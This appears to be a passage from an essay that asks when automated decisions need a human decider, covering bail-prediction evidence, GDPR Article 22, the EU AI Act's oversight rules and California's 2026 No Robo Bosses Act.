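Politicians often mix this argument with one about accuracy. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's new law on automated firing, as saying that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". That reason for keeping people in charge holds only while people make fewer or less harmful errors than the systems do. McNerney also said that AI must remain a tool under human control, which would apply even to a perfect system.

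But a less accurate decider harms the people it judges. Grove and Meehl thought it unethical to use the less accurate of two methods when the decision matters to someone's life. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that judges who followed an algorithm's predictions when deciding bail could jail up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the algorithm was a statistical one built from court records, not a language model. If the estimate is even roughly right, thousands of people went to jail because a human made the decision, and the judges' accountability may have done them little good.

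An organisation can take responsibility for a machine's decisions without having a person make each one. A hospital answers for a faulty blood analyser, even when nobody there could have predicted the fault. A benefits office could accept a duty to explain a model's refusals, reverse the wrong ones and compensate the claimants. That would help claimants more than having a named officer approve 200 refusals a day. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

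The case for a human decider is most convincing where the decision itself expresses something. When a court sentences a man to prison, it speaks for other people in condemning what he did, and it is hard to see how a program could condemn anyone. The case is also fairly convincing where a rule leaves its standard open, as one requiring "good cause" does, because someone with authority should set that standard. Neither reason applies to checking whether a form arrived on time. Even where they do apply, anyone who prefers a human should be willing to say how many extra mistakes would be too many.

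### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

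A decision needs more than a human signature to count as human. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. By the same reasoning, an organisation that buys in a language model's recommendations and nearly always follows them may come under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though its own staff make the formal decision.

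These protections may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring and credit. Makers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training that covered this kind of problem. For systems that identify people from a distance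 by their faces or other physical features, the Act also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately, which comes closer to the independent judgement that makes a review useful.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the article's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the law making the change took effect in July 2026.

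California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use it if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice with a contact for questions, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used. The rules start on 1 July 2027, according to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

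The law fails to define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that the system used. A manager could apparently comply by rereading the timecards, without opening the file that shows the employee was on leave. Employers still have some reason to keep proper records, because once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

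The law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom objected to that bill's "unfocused notification requirements", even for harmless tools, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. Unions can agree to waive the new rules in a contract that includes certain other protections.

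PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a separate California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The law would protect the patient with sore eyes if he went to a clinic. But if he asks a general chatbot at home and acts on the answer, none of these rules gives him a reviewer or an appeal, because no organisation has made a decision about him.
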